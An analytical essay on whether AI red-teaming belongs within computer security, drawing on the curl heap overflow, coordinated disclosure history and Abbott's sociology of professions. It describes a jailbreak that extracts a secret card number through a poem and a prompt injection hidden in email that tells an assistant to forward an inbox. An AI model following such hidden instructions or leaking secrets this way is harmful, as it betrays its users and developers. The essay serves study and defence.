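# Differences between software vulnerabilities and AI model failures, and the profession they predict

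## Software vulnerabilities, AI model failures and how security became a profession

AI red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by acting as an adversary would. For the chatbots and agents that companies now sell, this mostly means trying to get a model to say or do something its developer wants to prevent. The name, much of the vocabulary and many of the people come from computer security, an older field whose practitioners find flaws in software, report them and get them fixed. Since the early 1990s, security work has gone from a hobby with a criminal reputation to an ordinary paid job. Whether AI red-teaming will develop the same way depends partly on how closely a flaw in a model resembles a flaw in a program.

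### The life of one bug

A software vulnerability is a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows "the violation of an explicit ...". This definition comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps software makers and the people who find flaws in their products deal with those flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) uses it in reporting on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with Stanford in July 2022. A security policy is a rule about who may do what with a system. Organisations write some policies down, such as a rule that only administrators may read the password file, but most are implicit, such as the rule that a website should not take over its visitors' computers. The cause of a vulnerability can be a programming mistake, a design decision, a bad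 configuration, or two systems that interact in a way nobody expected.

Curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and many other applications rely on its library, libcurl. It can send traffic through a SOCKS5 proxy, an intermediary server that people use to reach the Tor anonymity network or to get out of a company's internal network. The code that connected to the proxy made everything else wait, which hurt applications running many transfers at once. This was an old item on the project's list of issues when curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rewrote the code so that it could pause and resume. He merged the change on 14 February 2020, as he recounts in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023), and shipped it in version 7.69.0.

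The rewrite contained a mistake. A hostname (the "example.com" part of an address) can be at most 255 bytes long when curl passes it to a SOCKS5 proxy. According to the project's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), curl should have looked up the numerical address for any longer name itself and given the proxy only that address. A variable recorded this choice, but the function now restarted whenever more data arrived from the network, and each restart set the variable again. If the proxy answered slowly, the choice was lost, and curl copied the overlong name into a stretch of memory too small for it. The excess overwrote adjacent memory, an error programmers call a buffer overflow. The program may crash, or an attacker who has chosen the excess bytes carefully may be able to run code on the machine.

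The bug was in released versions for more than three and a half years. In *CVE-2023-38545*, raysatiro (2023), who reported it to the project, listed four conditions for an attack: the user has told curl to let the proxy look up names, the buffer is smaller than about 65 kilobytes, the proxy's greeting arrives late, and the attacker supplies a hostname longer than the buffer. According to the report, all four could occur together when someone using Tor with an application built on libcurl connects to a hostile site that redirects to an extremely long address.

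The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives every publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier, so that a developer and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. This one is CVE-2023-38545. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard list of properties for deciding which flaws to fix first. Stenberg's project rated the flaw's severity as high. CVSS scoring is less exact than it looks. Cybersecurity Help's *Heap-based buffer overflow in cURL* (2023) gives a CVSS code for a local attack but lists the attack route as remote in the same entry. The code also records no special preconditions, which is hard to reconcile with raysatiro's four.

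On 11 October 2023 the curl project published its advisory together with a corrected version, 8.4.0. A code change that removes a specific vulnerability is called a patch. Prelude Security's *CVE-2023-38545 (curl heap buffer overflow)* noted that this one reached users through curl's website and the various Linux distributions. Curl's developers could not install it for them, so everyone with a version from 7.69.0 to 8.3.0 had to do it themselves. Someone unable to upgrade that week could have told curl to stop passing hostnames to the proxy. That would have been a mitigation, a measure that makes a flaw rarer, harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves the bad code in place. Once a machine runs 8.4.0, the bug is gone, and anyone can check this by sending a long hostname through a slow proxy.

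Security teams go through this routine tens of thousands of times a year, and in 2026 AI tools put it under strain. In June the incident responders' forum FIRST expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By 18 November the count had passed 100,000, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. Some of the growth comes from two large cataloguers adding old records, but much of it is real. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, 401 of which it had found itself, up from 11 fixes in the equivalent update a year before, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The same article, from July, found no rise in the number of flaws that attackers were exploiting. Finding flaws, once the hard and glamorous part of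 security work, is getting easier, and Help Net Security describes AI tools surfacing more of them than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch.

### What a language model does, and how it fails

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts them until the function predicts well how text continues across an enormous body of writing. To answer a question, the model takes all the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all the probability is on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but a dozen words share it after "My favourite colour is", so two runs may well give different answers.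 The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

Developers then train the model further to be useful and to decline certain requests, and they often put filters and access rules around it. These measures are its safeguards. Refusing is a tendency that training has put into the model's parameters, along with grammar and facts, rather than a rule that someone wrote as code inside the model.

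At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted. The tasks, as CSET described them, included getting a model to reveal a (fake) credit card number and getting it to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem. Suppose the model has the card number in its instructions, with an order to keep it secret. A contestant asks for the number and the model refuses. The contestant then asks for a poem in which the number of words in each line matches a digit of the card number, and the model writes it. The contestant now has little more than a transcript. They can't identify a faulty line of code or the version that introduced the mistake, and they can't be certain that the same request will work tomorrow. The developer can train the model against such poems or add a filter that looks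 for card numbers, but testing either fix with one poem doesn't show whether the next one will get through.

The maths task is harder to describe as a security problem, because a wrong sum violates no security policy and needs no attacker. The broader term "AI model failure" covers any output or action by a model that its developer or the public has reason to prevent, whether or not an attacker caused it. It includes the leaked card number, the wrong sum, and helpful directions for making a weapon, where the model works perfectly and the problem is who is asking.

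Most of the attacks that testers try are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak, like the poem, is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks are usually written in ordinary language, so anyone who can type can attempt one. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instruction in one stream of tokens, and it may follow the instruction instead of treating it as text to summarise.

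The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Prompt injection therefore fits CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability fairly well, because it violates an unwritten but very clear policy that strangers may not give orders to someone else's assistant. A jailbreak violates the developer's policy on what the model should not say, and outsiders may reasonably disagree with that policy.

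### Red-teaming, from the Cold War to chatbots

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. They trace the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The security field adopted both terms. Its red teams try to get into a building or network as a real intruder would, while a blue team defends it. Their work is similar to that of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to look for vulnerabilities in their systems, but a red team starts with a particular adversary and considers what that adversary would target.

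AI companies borrowed the term "red-teaming" from security and broadened it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which doesn't require a network intruder. The order counted discriminatory outputs and "undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws. CSET reports that some experts consider attacking a chatbot with clever prompts closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the security sense. It also points out that a focus on prompts leaves out older kinds of attack, such as stealing the model.

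Companies use the term "red-teaming" for quite different exercises. Feffer and colleagues compared six, among them Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. Some used hand-picked experts, some used crowds, and some used language models to attack other language models. Crowds working under time limits tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to provoke. Only half of the exercises led to the publication of specific examples of bad behaviour. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". All six cases date from the first years of the practice and rest on what companies chose to disclose, so they are better evidence of how inconsistent early practice was than of the standard today. A harder problem to resolve is what counts as problematic behaviour and who gets to define it, which nobody had to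 ask about curl. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, after 26 interviews and observation at three public events.

### How hackers became security professionals

People argued for a long time, including about Windows, before they agreed on what counts as a software flaw and what someone who finds one may do with it. Goerzen and Coleman recount this history in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), using archives and dozens of interviews. *From subversives to CEOs* is an abridged version.

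In the early 1990s the hacker scene consisted of hobbyists who swapped information about security holes. Official news came from CERT, whose advisories passed through an intermediary and were often vague. In November 1993 Scott Chasin opened a mailing list, Bugtraq, where anyone could post a flaw in full. People at NASA and universities posted alongside underground hackers. Supporters of "full disclosure" argued that the underground already knew the attack methods, so secrecy only kept them from the administrators who had to defend their machines, and that publicity made vendors act. Opponents said that the list helped attackers and that pressing vendors this way amounted to extortion. The opponents had a point, since Bugtraq's moderators later had to deal with stolen card numbers and exploit code that hid Trojan horses, but the pressure did make vendors act.

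Microsoft received most of the public criticism. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Most of the security community saw this as a flaw, but Microsoft denied that it was one and told customers to protect their administrator accounts. That summer some Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics. One of them, Peiter Zatko, later said he had been about to walk out after seven minutes. The public criticism continued for years. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring from the hacker scene. One recruit, Window Snyder, came from @stake, a company that had bought the Boston hacker group L0pht.

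Vendors and finders accused each other of irresponsibility, either for publishing a flaw without a patch or for being slow to provide one. CERT/CC concluded that the term "responsible disclosure" should be avoided, and it prefers "coordinated disclosure" for the procedure that came out of this dispute. The finder reports the flaw privately and negotiates a publication date with the vendor, sometimes through a third party. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination* contrasts this with an arrangement in which the finder sets the timetable and the vendor has to keep up. The procedure worked well for the curl flaw, whose report, advisory and patch all became public on the same day.

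Jobs came along with the procedure. Some companies began to pay bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who report flaws, and consultancies hired out people who could break into systems. In HackerOne's interview *Hacker AFK*, the security specialist Jason Haddix remembers L0pht and the small consultancies as the firms that let hackers "work legit". He says that web developers followed once knowing how websites work became an advantage in attacking them. After the attacks of September 2001, governments wanted people with these skills too. Employers could check for certificates such as the CISSP, which is based on a broad exam about security knowledge, and the OSCP, which is based on a practical test in which the candidate breaks into a set of machines. Unlike a doctor's licence, neither is required to practise.

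Does all this make security a profession? The Department of Homeland Security commissioned a study of the matter, as CompTIA's *Professionalizing the National Cyber Workforce* records, and the answer in National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce* (2013) was: not yet, and not as a whole. The work demanded specialised knowledge and intensive training, but the occupations in it had not "sufficiently crystallized into specific professions", and they were too various to treat as one. The council wanted two conditions met before anyone professionalised a particular security job:

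- The job has settled characteristics: stable skills, stable boundaries with other jobs, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards.
- There is credible evidence of something wrong with the present workforce, such as a lack of skill or doubts about its legitimacy or accountability.

Even then, the benefits had to outweigh the drawbacks. Entry requirements keep people out of a field that already has too few, a certificate can create false certainty about who is good, and a standard may be out of date by the time a committee agrees on it. The council expected parts of the field to qualify eventually. So in 2013, twenty years after Bugtraq began, security had employers, conferences and shared procedures but was not yet a profession. If AI red-teaming practitioners still disagree about what red-teaming is as much as Feffer and colleagues found, their field would have trouble meeting the first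 condition today.

### Abbott's account of professions

The council's criteria help to decide whether an occupation should become a profession, but they are less help in explaining why some occupations manage it and others do not. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered a theory of this in *The System of Professions* (1988), in which professions compete for jurisdiction. He defines jurisdiction as "the link between a profession and its work" (quoted in Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011, *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*), meaning an occupation's recognised control over a kind of problem. An occupation claims jurisdiction in the workplace, before the public and in law, and it bases the claim on specialised knowledge that lets it "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (Abbott, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*).

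Abbott calls these acts diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor diagnoses an infection and treats it with an antibiotic. Inference is the reasoning in between, and it matters most when the diagnosis does not dictate the treatment. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control* gives the example of an engineer with a broken bridge, who cannot reuse the drawings of the last bridge she repaired and must do new calculations that a layman could not. An occupation that reduces its inference to a routine weakens its claim to the work, because others can then follow the routine.

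The three acts rest on abstract knowledge, usually developed by academics. Newcomers are trained in it, and practitioners draw their authority from it. Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice*, studied a field where academic work did not produce this authority. Universities and funders wanted someone to measure the quality of research, and scholars proposed 169 citation metrics from 1972 onwards, but no community of specialists had the standing to say which were sound. The metrics of the companies that owned the citation databases became the standard by default. Demand for expert judgment therefore does not guarantee that a profession will supply it, because whoever owns the data or the tools may do so instead.

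In Abbott's scheme, one occupation rarely wins outright, and most contests end in some form of sharing. One occupation may work under another, as nurses have traditionally worked under doctors. Two may divide a task, as in Kroezen and colleagues' example of a doctor diagnosing and a nurse then prescribing. One may keep control of the knowledge while others do the work, or win only the right to advise. Different practitioners may also serve different clients. A review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, concludes that the theory can indicate where occupations will fight over work but not who will win, because it has too many variables and no rule for weighing them.

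In Abbott's terms, Raysatiro diagnosed the curl flaw and did at least part of the inference, working out when a long hostname would do harm. The project's developers carried out the treatment. Security researchers have seldom controlled the treatment of other people's software, but in the 1990s they gained a way to force it by publishing their findings. Later they also gained a shared vocabulary of diagnosis that vendors accept. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot can publish too, but the developer may dispute that the output was a failure at all, only a biologist may be able to tell whether it was dangerous, and there may be no patch to demand. The following sections examine which of the three acts AI red-teamers control, and for which kinds of failure.

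## The case for treating AI red-teaming as a branch of security

Perhaps AI red-teaming needs no occupation of its own. If finding flaws in AI products mostly takes the diagnosis and inference that security people already practise, they can learn how models work, as they once learned how websites work, and do the job themselves. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) defend this view at length in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of the red-teaming that security teams do, and they want the two kinds of team to merge. Much of their argument is right, although three of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, so in Abbott's terms they are claiming jurisdiction for their own field.

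### Why testing the model is not enough

They count a test as red-teaming only if the testers imitate an adversary. An adversary who wants a company's customer records will use whichever route is easier, whether that is the chatbot or a badly configured database behind it. Most AI products offer both kinds of route because they consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. A customer service assistant, for instance, might need a login page, a store of help articles, a program that assembles the prompt, and connections to the systems that look up orders and pay refunds. A team that attacks only the model misses routes that a real attacker would try, as does a conventional security team that attacks everything except the model.

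Combining the two teams' reports wouldn't fully solve this, because components that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, and good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Casey's *You can't firewall a conversation* describes an incident of each kind. At Asana, the code that should have kept customers apart had a mistake that exposed organisations' data to one another. The mistake was in an MCP server, a program that connects models to outside data and tools, and nobody would have found it by prompting the model on its own. At Lenovo, a prompt injection changed a chatbot's role, and the systems behind the chatbot then acted on its requests without checking whether anyone had authorised them. Someone testing only the model would have recorded another successful prompt injection, whereas someone testing the whole system could have recommended an authorisation check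 on the server, which is an ordinary software fix. Casey is an executive at the security company F5 and gives only a few lines to each case, but both are the kind of failure we would expect if the argument is right.

### What security would bring

All this shows that somebody should test the whole system, but not who should do it. Sinha and colleagues assign the work to security because security already has the procedures, and they expect extending these to be faster and cheaper than starting again.

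The first of these procedures is to agree on rules of engagement before testing begins. A security red team and the organisation that hosts it settle what the testers may attack, what is off limits, which adversary they will imitate, who receives the report and when anyone may publish. The rules also protect the testers legally. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that the usage policies of leading AI providers often gave no protection to outsiders doing research in good faith. They also criticise researchers for often skipping the normal steps of disclosure. They think better coordination might have kept Google from releasing models with a data leak that OpenAI had already patched.

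Threat modelling means working out who would attack a system, what they want, what resources they have and which methods they use. This determines what a red team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a team testing a bank, where lockpicks are essential for testing the doors but look suspicious if the team plans to talk its way past the staff. Threat modelling for jailbreaks raises the awkward question of whether the attacker could have found the forbidden answer with a web search. Sinha and colleagues repeat others' complaint that jailbreak researchers tend to ignore this question and compete over small gains in success rate.

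Security testers have also had large shared collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, for years, whereas in 2025 the open-source tools for attacking models were mostly leftover research code that nobody reliably maintained. This part of the argument is already becoming dated, because the missing tools are arriving. In May 2026 Microsoft's AI Red Team released RAMPART, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* (2026) describes. A developer writes an attack, such as a prompt injection, as an ordinary software test, and RAMPART runs it every time someone changes the code. Because a model's answers vary, the developer can have the test run several times and choose how many passes are enough. Microsoft's incident responders took one reported flaw, generated 100 variants of it, applied mitigations and ran the variants again. Ram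 Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, says that this took hours instead of weeks, though that is Microsoft's own figure for its own tool. RAMPART adds to the way programmers already test software, which is the form Sinha and colleagues would have chosen.

### What a count of papers can show

Sinha and colleagues argue that the two fields have drifted apart, citing an earlier review in which several of them covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on security red-teaming. The reviewers sorted what the papers reported by the stages of a security engagement. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage (where the rules of engagement are set), scanning a system to see what it exposes, analysing it for vulnerabilities, or exploiting its conventional software. The security papers covered the stages better, but none of them described an attack on an AI component, which all 99 AI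 papers did.

Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a vendor's summary of the same review, adds that 93 of the 99 AI papers covered only direct attacks through the prompt and that 8 reported responsible disclosure. These numbers are second-hand. The summary also gives the share of jailbreaking as 85 per cent, which doesn't obviously match 93 out of 99.

The count is good evidence that two groups of researchers study different things and seldom meet, but much weaker evidence about what working red teams do. The split between 99 and none may partly reflect how the papers were sorted, since a paper about attacking a language model would naturally be classed as AI whoever wrote it. Academics who test a model in their own lab have no client, so they have no rules of engagement to report. Company teams do have clients, but they publish little of their work.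 Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations on Microsoft's AI Red Team, says in the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her team works with product developers before release and tailors each test to the systems and data that the product can reach. That sounds much like the planning missing from all 99 papers, but one manager's description of her own team can't show that such planning is common.

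Having procedures does not guarantee that they work. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says on the same podcast that people in security find it very hard to measure what works. When a board asks how much harm a new defence will prevent, its security chief struggles to answer. Sinha and colleagues show that security's methods are older, more complete and more widely shared. But their position most needs a trial comparing how much a merged team and two separate teams find in the same product, and they don't have one.

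### Earlier technologies and the reply to "different in kind"

Security has absorbed new technologies before. Sinha and colleagues cite the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and say that security both imposed its structure on each one and changed to fit it. These are real successes, but the three technologies are more like each other than like a chatbot. The internet let strangers reach a company's machines, the cloud moved the company's data onto someone else's machines, and connected devices put computers into cameras and thermostats. In all three, a flaw still mainly let the wrong person see, change or shut down a system.

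The paper only briefly mentions a closer precedent, the self-driving car. Researchers built virtual simulators to test whether an attack on the communications between vehicles could cause a collision. Security researchers did have to learn to judge a new kind of harm in this case, crashes instead of stolen records, but they still started by assuming an attacker.

Opponents argue that AI systems differ in kind from software and so need their own disclosure centres and bug bounties. They also worry that security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues cite Peterson's *AI Red Teaming* (2025) for this second objection, a post by a marketing lead at the AI security company TrojAI. More authoritative figures, including OpenAI board member Zico Kolter in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, also doubt that AI security is just cybersecurity with AI added.

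Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ in kind, the vulnerabilities do not, because adversaries don't distinguish between an AI problem and a software problem. But a burglar may be equally willing to climb through a window or forge a letter from the landlord, and a locksmith can't help with forged letters. The attacker's indifference is a reason to have one plan that covers both kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that the same training prepares a person to test for both.

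The rest of the paper gives reasons to doubt it. AI systems work in domains such as language and images, where conventional software does poorly. They fail in ways people don't predict, and it is often hard to find out why. Many of their flaws have no known fix, although Sinha and colleagues point out that this is already true of a few security flaws, such as the Spectre flaws in processors and the weaknesses of internet routing.

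Microsoft's experience suggests that the adjustment can be large. When Siva Kumar started the company's AI red team in 2019, it attacked machine learning systems the way security teams attacked everything else. Those attacks stopped working when GPT-4 arrived, he says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). The team had to rebuild its tools and rethink its job. It succeeded, which supports the case that security can absorb AI red-teaming, but Sinha and colleagues' phrase "readily incorporated" understates the difficulty.

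### Agents and "the entire car"

The case for this view grows stronger as AI products take on more tasks. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching a database or paying a refund, as well as writing text. A chatbot that quotes the wrong refund leaves the company with a complaint, but an agent can pay that refund and lose the money. The cause may be the model, its permissions or a payment system that accepts its requests without enough checks. Pete Bryan, the technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, told CSO Online that agents combine all the risks of traditional software with all those of AI, and that this is bringing the two kinds of red team together. Westerhoff goes further in the Microsoft Research podcast. She says that many of the problems her team discusses are traditional security vulnerabilities, and that "we're evolving security to include AI" instead of creating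 a new industry.

Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, gives clients the same advice by comparing an AI system to a car. The model is the engine, and the databases, customer records and payment systems are the rest of the vehicle, so they should "red team the entire car". Some companies won't pay for such a broad test. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* prices basic automated testing at about $25,000 and a full assessment at up to $200,000, so a company in a hurry has a good reason to test only the model.

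As of June 2026, Microsoft's teams worked closely together but remained separate organisations, so the convergence that Bryan describes is partly a forecast. He also expects the "AI" in AI red-teaming to become redundant one day, because he thinks everyone will use AI in their own testing. He was not predicting that the specialism will vanish.

### A refund policy that did not exist

Sherrets's own example is a problem for the security view because it involved no attack. Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a customer about a refund policy for bereaved travellers that the airline did not have. The customer relied on it, and in the legal dispute that followed, the airline was held responsible for what its chatbot had said.

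Threat modelling can cover a wide range of adversaries and still miss the bereaved customer. Siva Kumar says that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states. His team now also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with no expertise and plenty of time. But the teenager is still trying to make the system misbehave. The customer asked an honest question, so an exercise that starts by identifying the adversary does not cover them.

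Security vendors have come close to covering such failures. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026) describes automated attacks, some of which try to get a customer service model to make legal or business commitments it has no authority to make. A model that fails these tests probably needs work, and the tests may well reveal weaknesses that honest customers would also run into. But passing them is only weak evidence of how often the model invents a policy when nobody is attacking it. To measure that, someone has to ask the model many ordinary questions and compare its answers with the airline's real rules, which is useful work that most people would call quality control.

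Sinha and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that traditional red-teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations, while AI also brings psychological and social harms, and they advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about these. They recommend chemists or virologists for assessing whether a model could help someone develop a weapon. They also discuss systems that act against their developers' intentions, where the software itself is the adversary, and suggest a parallel with security's experience of disloyal employees. The parallel seems reasonable because a disloyal employee is still an opponent, unlike a chatbot that gets the refund rules wrong.

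Others who want AI testers to learn from security take a broader view of red-teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that testers fixate on models and neglect decades of security experience, but they think security has narrowed red-teaming into a purely adversarial exercise. They want the team, including lawyers, managers and ethicists, to ask what the organisation did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions, starting before anything is built. At Air Canada, a lawyer on the team might have asked whether the company would have to honour whatever its chatbot promised. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, place the work within the established testing and evaluation of software. That field is broader than security because software testers have always looked for ordinary mistakes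 as well as ways for attackers to get in.

### The job this view predicts

If Sinha and colleagues are right, AI red-teaming will become a specialism within security, much as cloud security did. Its practitioners would start in ordinary security jobs and learn about models later. They would follow the same rules of engagement as other security staff and report flaws through the same channels. Any certificate in AI testing would supplement a general security one. Ben Risher already has roughly this career. According to Salesforce's *Ben Risher*, he researched previously unknown software flaws and worked on red teams before joining Salesforce, where he leads a small group that tests the company's models and products.

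Such a specialist would have a good claim to diagnosis and inference wherever someone attacks a deployed system. Others would mostly handle treatment, as they do in the rest of security. Westerhoff compares her team to a warning light and the product developers to the mechanic. Joining security would also give AI red-teamers a career ladder and a code of conduct that they would otherwise have to build. This would help with the first of the National Research Council's two conditions, although in 2013 the council did not think that security as a whole had met it either.

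The paper leaves open whether security teams should add AI expertise or AI teams should add security expertise. Either approach would test the whole system, but only the first clearly makes AI red-teaming a branch of security. In the second, people trained in machine learning keep the job and learn security skills as they need them.

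## The case that AI model failures are different in kind

If flaws in models and flaws in software are much the same, as Sinha and colleagues believe, it matters less which of these teams does the work. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, CSET and Stanford held a workshop where security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials discussed how alike the two kinds of flaw are. In their report on the workshop, Musser and colleagues list four ways AI vulnerabilities differ from those of traditional software.

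### The workshop's four differences

Curl's bug came from a mistake in one function, whereas a flaw in a model generally comes from the interaction between its training data and its training algorithm. The same algorithm may produce the flaw with one dataset but not another, and developers often can't tell which until training is finished. Programmers' standard defence against hostile input is to keep the data a program reads apart from the commands it runs. Musser and colleagues note that the usual techniques for this don't generally carry over to AI. A language model, for example, is hard to defend this way because it receives instructions and data in a single stream of tokens.

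Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. Removing one may require the developer to train the model again, which can be very expensive and make the model worse at its ordinary work, and sometimes no repair is feasible. This is a problem for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps quiet until the vendor has a patch, because it is unclear how long the finder should wait if no patch is coming. One participant argued for more secrecy, because publishing would only help attackers. Another thought that secrecy was only meant to give the vendor time to write a patch, and that without one, users should be told about the flaw so that they could protect themselves. The workshop participants did not reach agreement.

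Flaws in models can also be short-lived or depend on where the model is running. Some companies retrain their models continually on new data, so a flaw may disappear before anyone investigates it. Others send one central model to many devices and then adjust each copy locally, as a phone keyboard might adapt to its owner's vocabulary. An attack or defence that works on one copy may therefore fail on another.

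Finally, people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. Researchers can fool an image recognition system with an adversarial example, a picture they have slightly altered. Wearing sunglasses also makes a facial recognition system less likely to recognise someone, whether they are hiding from the police or keeping the sun out of their eyes. Musser and colleagues see no easy way to separate worrying attacks from things that users do all the time.

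The participants still did not want separate institutions, because they thought the differences too weak to justify a second set of procedures. They expected CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure to be broad enough to cover many AI vulnerabilities. They took the same view of the law, even though many attacks on models may not involve the "unauthorized access" that much of the main US anti-hacking statute depends on. Musser and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider flaws in modern AI models "different in kind" from other vulnerabilities.

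So their list supports adapting security more than leaving it, but they warn organisations against handing AI work to existing security teams without extra training and resources. Several participants also thought that AI vulnerabilities were in some important respects more like algorithmic bias than like software vulnerabilities, which suggests a need for different experts. The date of the workshop matters too, because the attacks that Musser and colleagues describe are mostly on systems that recognise images or voices, and jailbreaks of ChatGPT appear only in an endnote.

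### Different from which part of security?

Musser and colleagues compare AI with "traditional software vulnerabilities", by which they mean flaws in operating systems, workstation applications, server software and mobile apps. They leave open whether the same differences would hold for hardware, industrial control systems, blockchain protocols or open-source software. Excluding open-source software is odd, since it includes traditional programs such as curl. The definition is narrow because it covers the flaws that most people who manage vulnerabilities know best. But a list of differences from desktop and server software can't show that models differ from everything security deals with.

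The difference in repair is smaller when the comparison includes hardware. A manufacturer can't remove a design flaw from processors it has already sold, and the operators of a power station may not be able to stop the machinery for every update. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that even in ordinary software, administrators often leave known vulnerabilities in place because patching is slow or difficult.

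Cloud services have much the same problem with short-lived flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee concede this in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), though they argue that AI needs its own disclosure process. Users of a cloud service can't see which version they are using, and after the company fixes a flaw, nobody outside can reproduce it. CVE entries for such services are rare. Most consumers also reach AI models through a company's servers, so this difference from software comes partly from how companies sell the models. Software flaws can depend on context too. CERT/CC recognises bad configuration as one cause of vulnerabilities, and every installation has its own configuration.

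Flaws that come from training data are harder to match with software vulnerabilities. Spammers have been evading filters for decades, so security people have long experience of attacks on systems that learn, but they never settled on a standard way to record the flaws those attacks exposed. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of one CVE entry for a flaw in a machine learning model, which let attackers copy Proofpoint's email filter and so get past it. When researchers found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number. By 2024, Cattell and colleagues listed two machine learning CVEs, and the newer one was for a flaw that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, a very familiar harm in software security.

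Musser and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of deciding what counts as a flaw is not necessarily unique to AI. The CVE programme copes with such disputes by generally letting a product's owner decide what is a vulnerability in it. This works less well when nobody is sure who the owner is. One company may have trained the original model and another may have fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use). Similar trouble arises in security with software that contains other people's components.

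The differences in repair and lifespan therefore look like differences of degree when AI model failures are compared with security problems as a whole. The stronger argument for treating model failures separately concerns how anyone establishes that a model has failed, and Cattell and colleagues base their proposal on it.

### Judging a model by its own description

They give two reasons why coordinated disclosure doesn't fit machine learning as it stands, the first of which is statistical. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless to the filter's developer. Thousands of missed emails may call for only more training data, but an easy method for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are at the other extreme, where a developer considers even one unacceptable. Somebody has to decide where between these extremes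 a report belongs and whether its examples are a fair sample.

The other reason is that bias can fall outside the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, this means that someone reads, alters or blocks something they shouldn't. A recruitment model that marks down applicants from one part of town does none of these. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a broader category, the "flaw", which is unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope" of a model.

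To make this usable, the vendor would publish a detailed model card, a document that describes what the model is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the vendor can't or won't fix within a year. The vendor of a malware detector might promise that the detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten. Someone who found it missing far more would submit the files and the detector's answers, and the vendor would accept or reject the report. After a rejection, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, because the vendor has an interest in the outcome and is often the only party with enough data to tell a real flaw from an unlucky sample. Panel members could examine confidential data without passing it to the finder. The examples in an accepted report would go into an automatic test, because a flaw fixed in one version may return in a later one.

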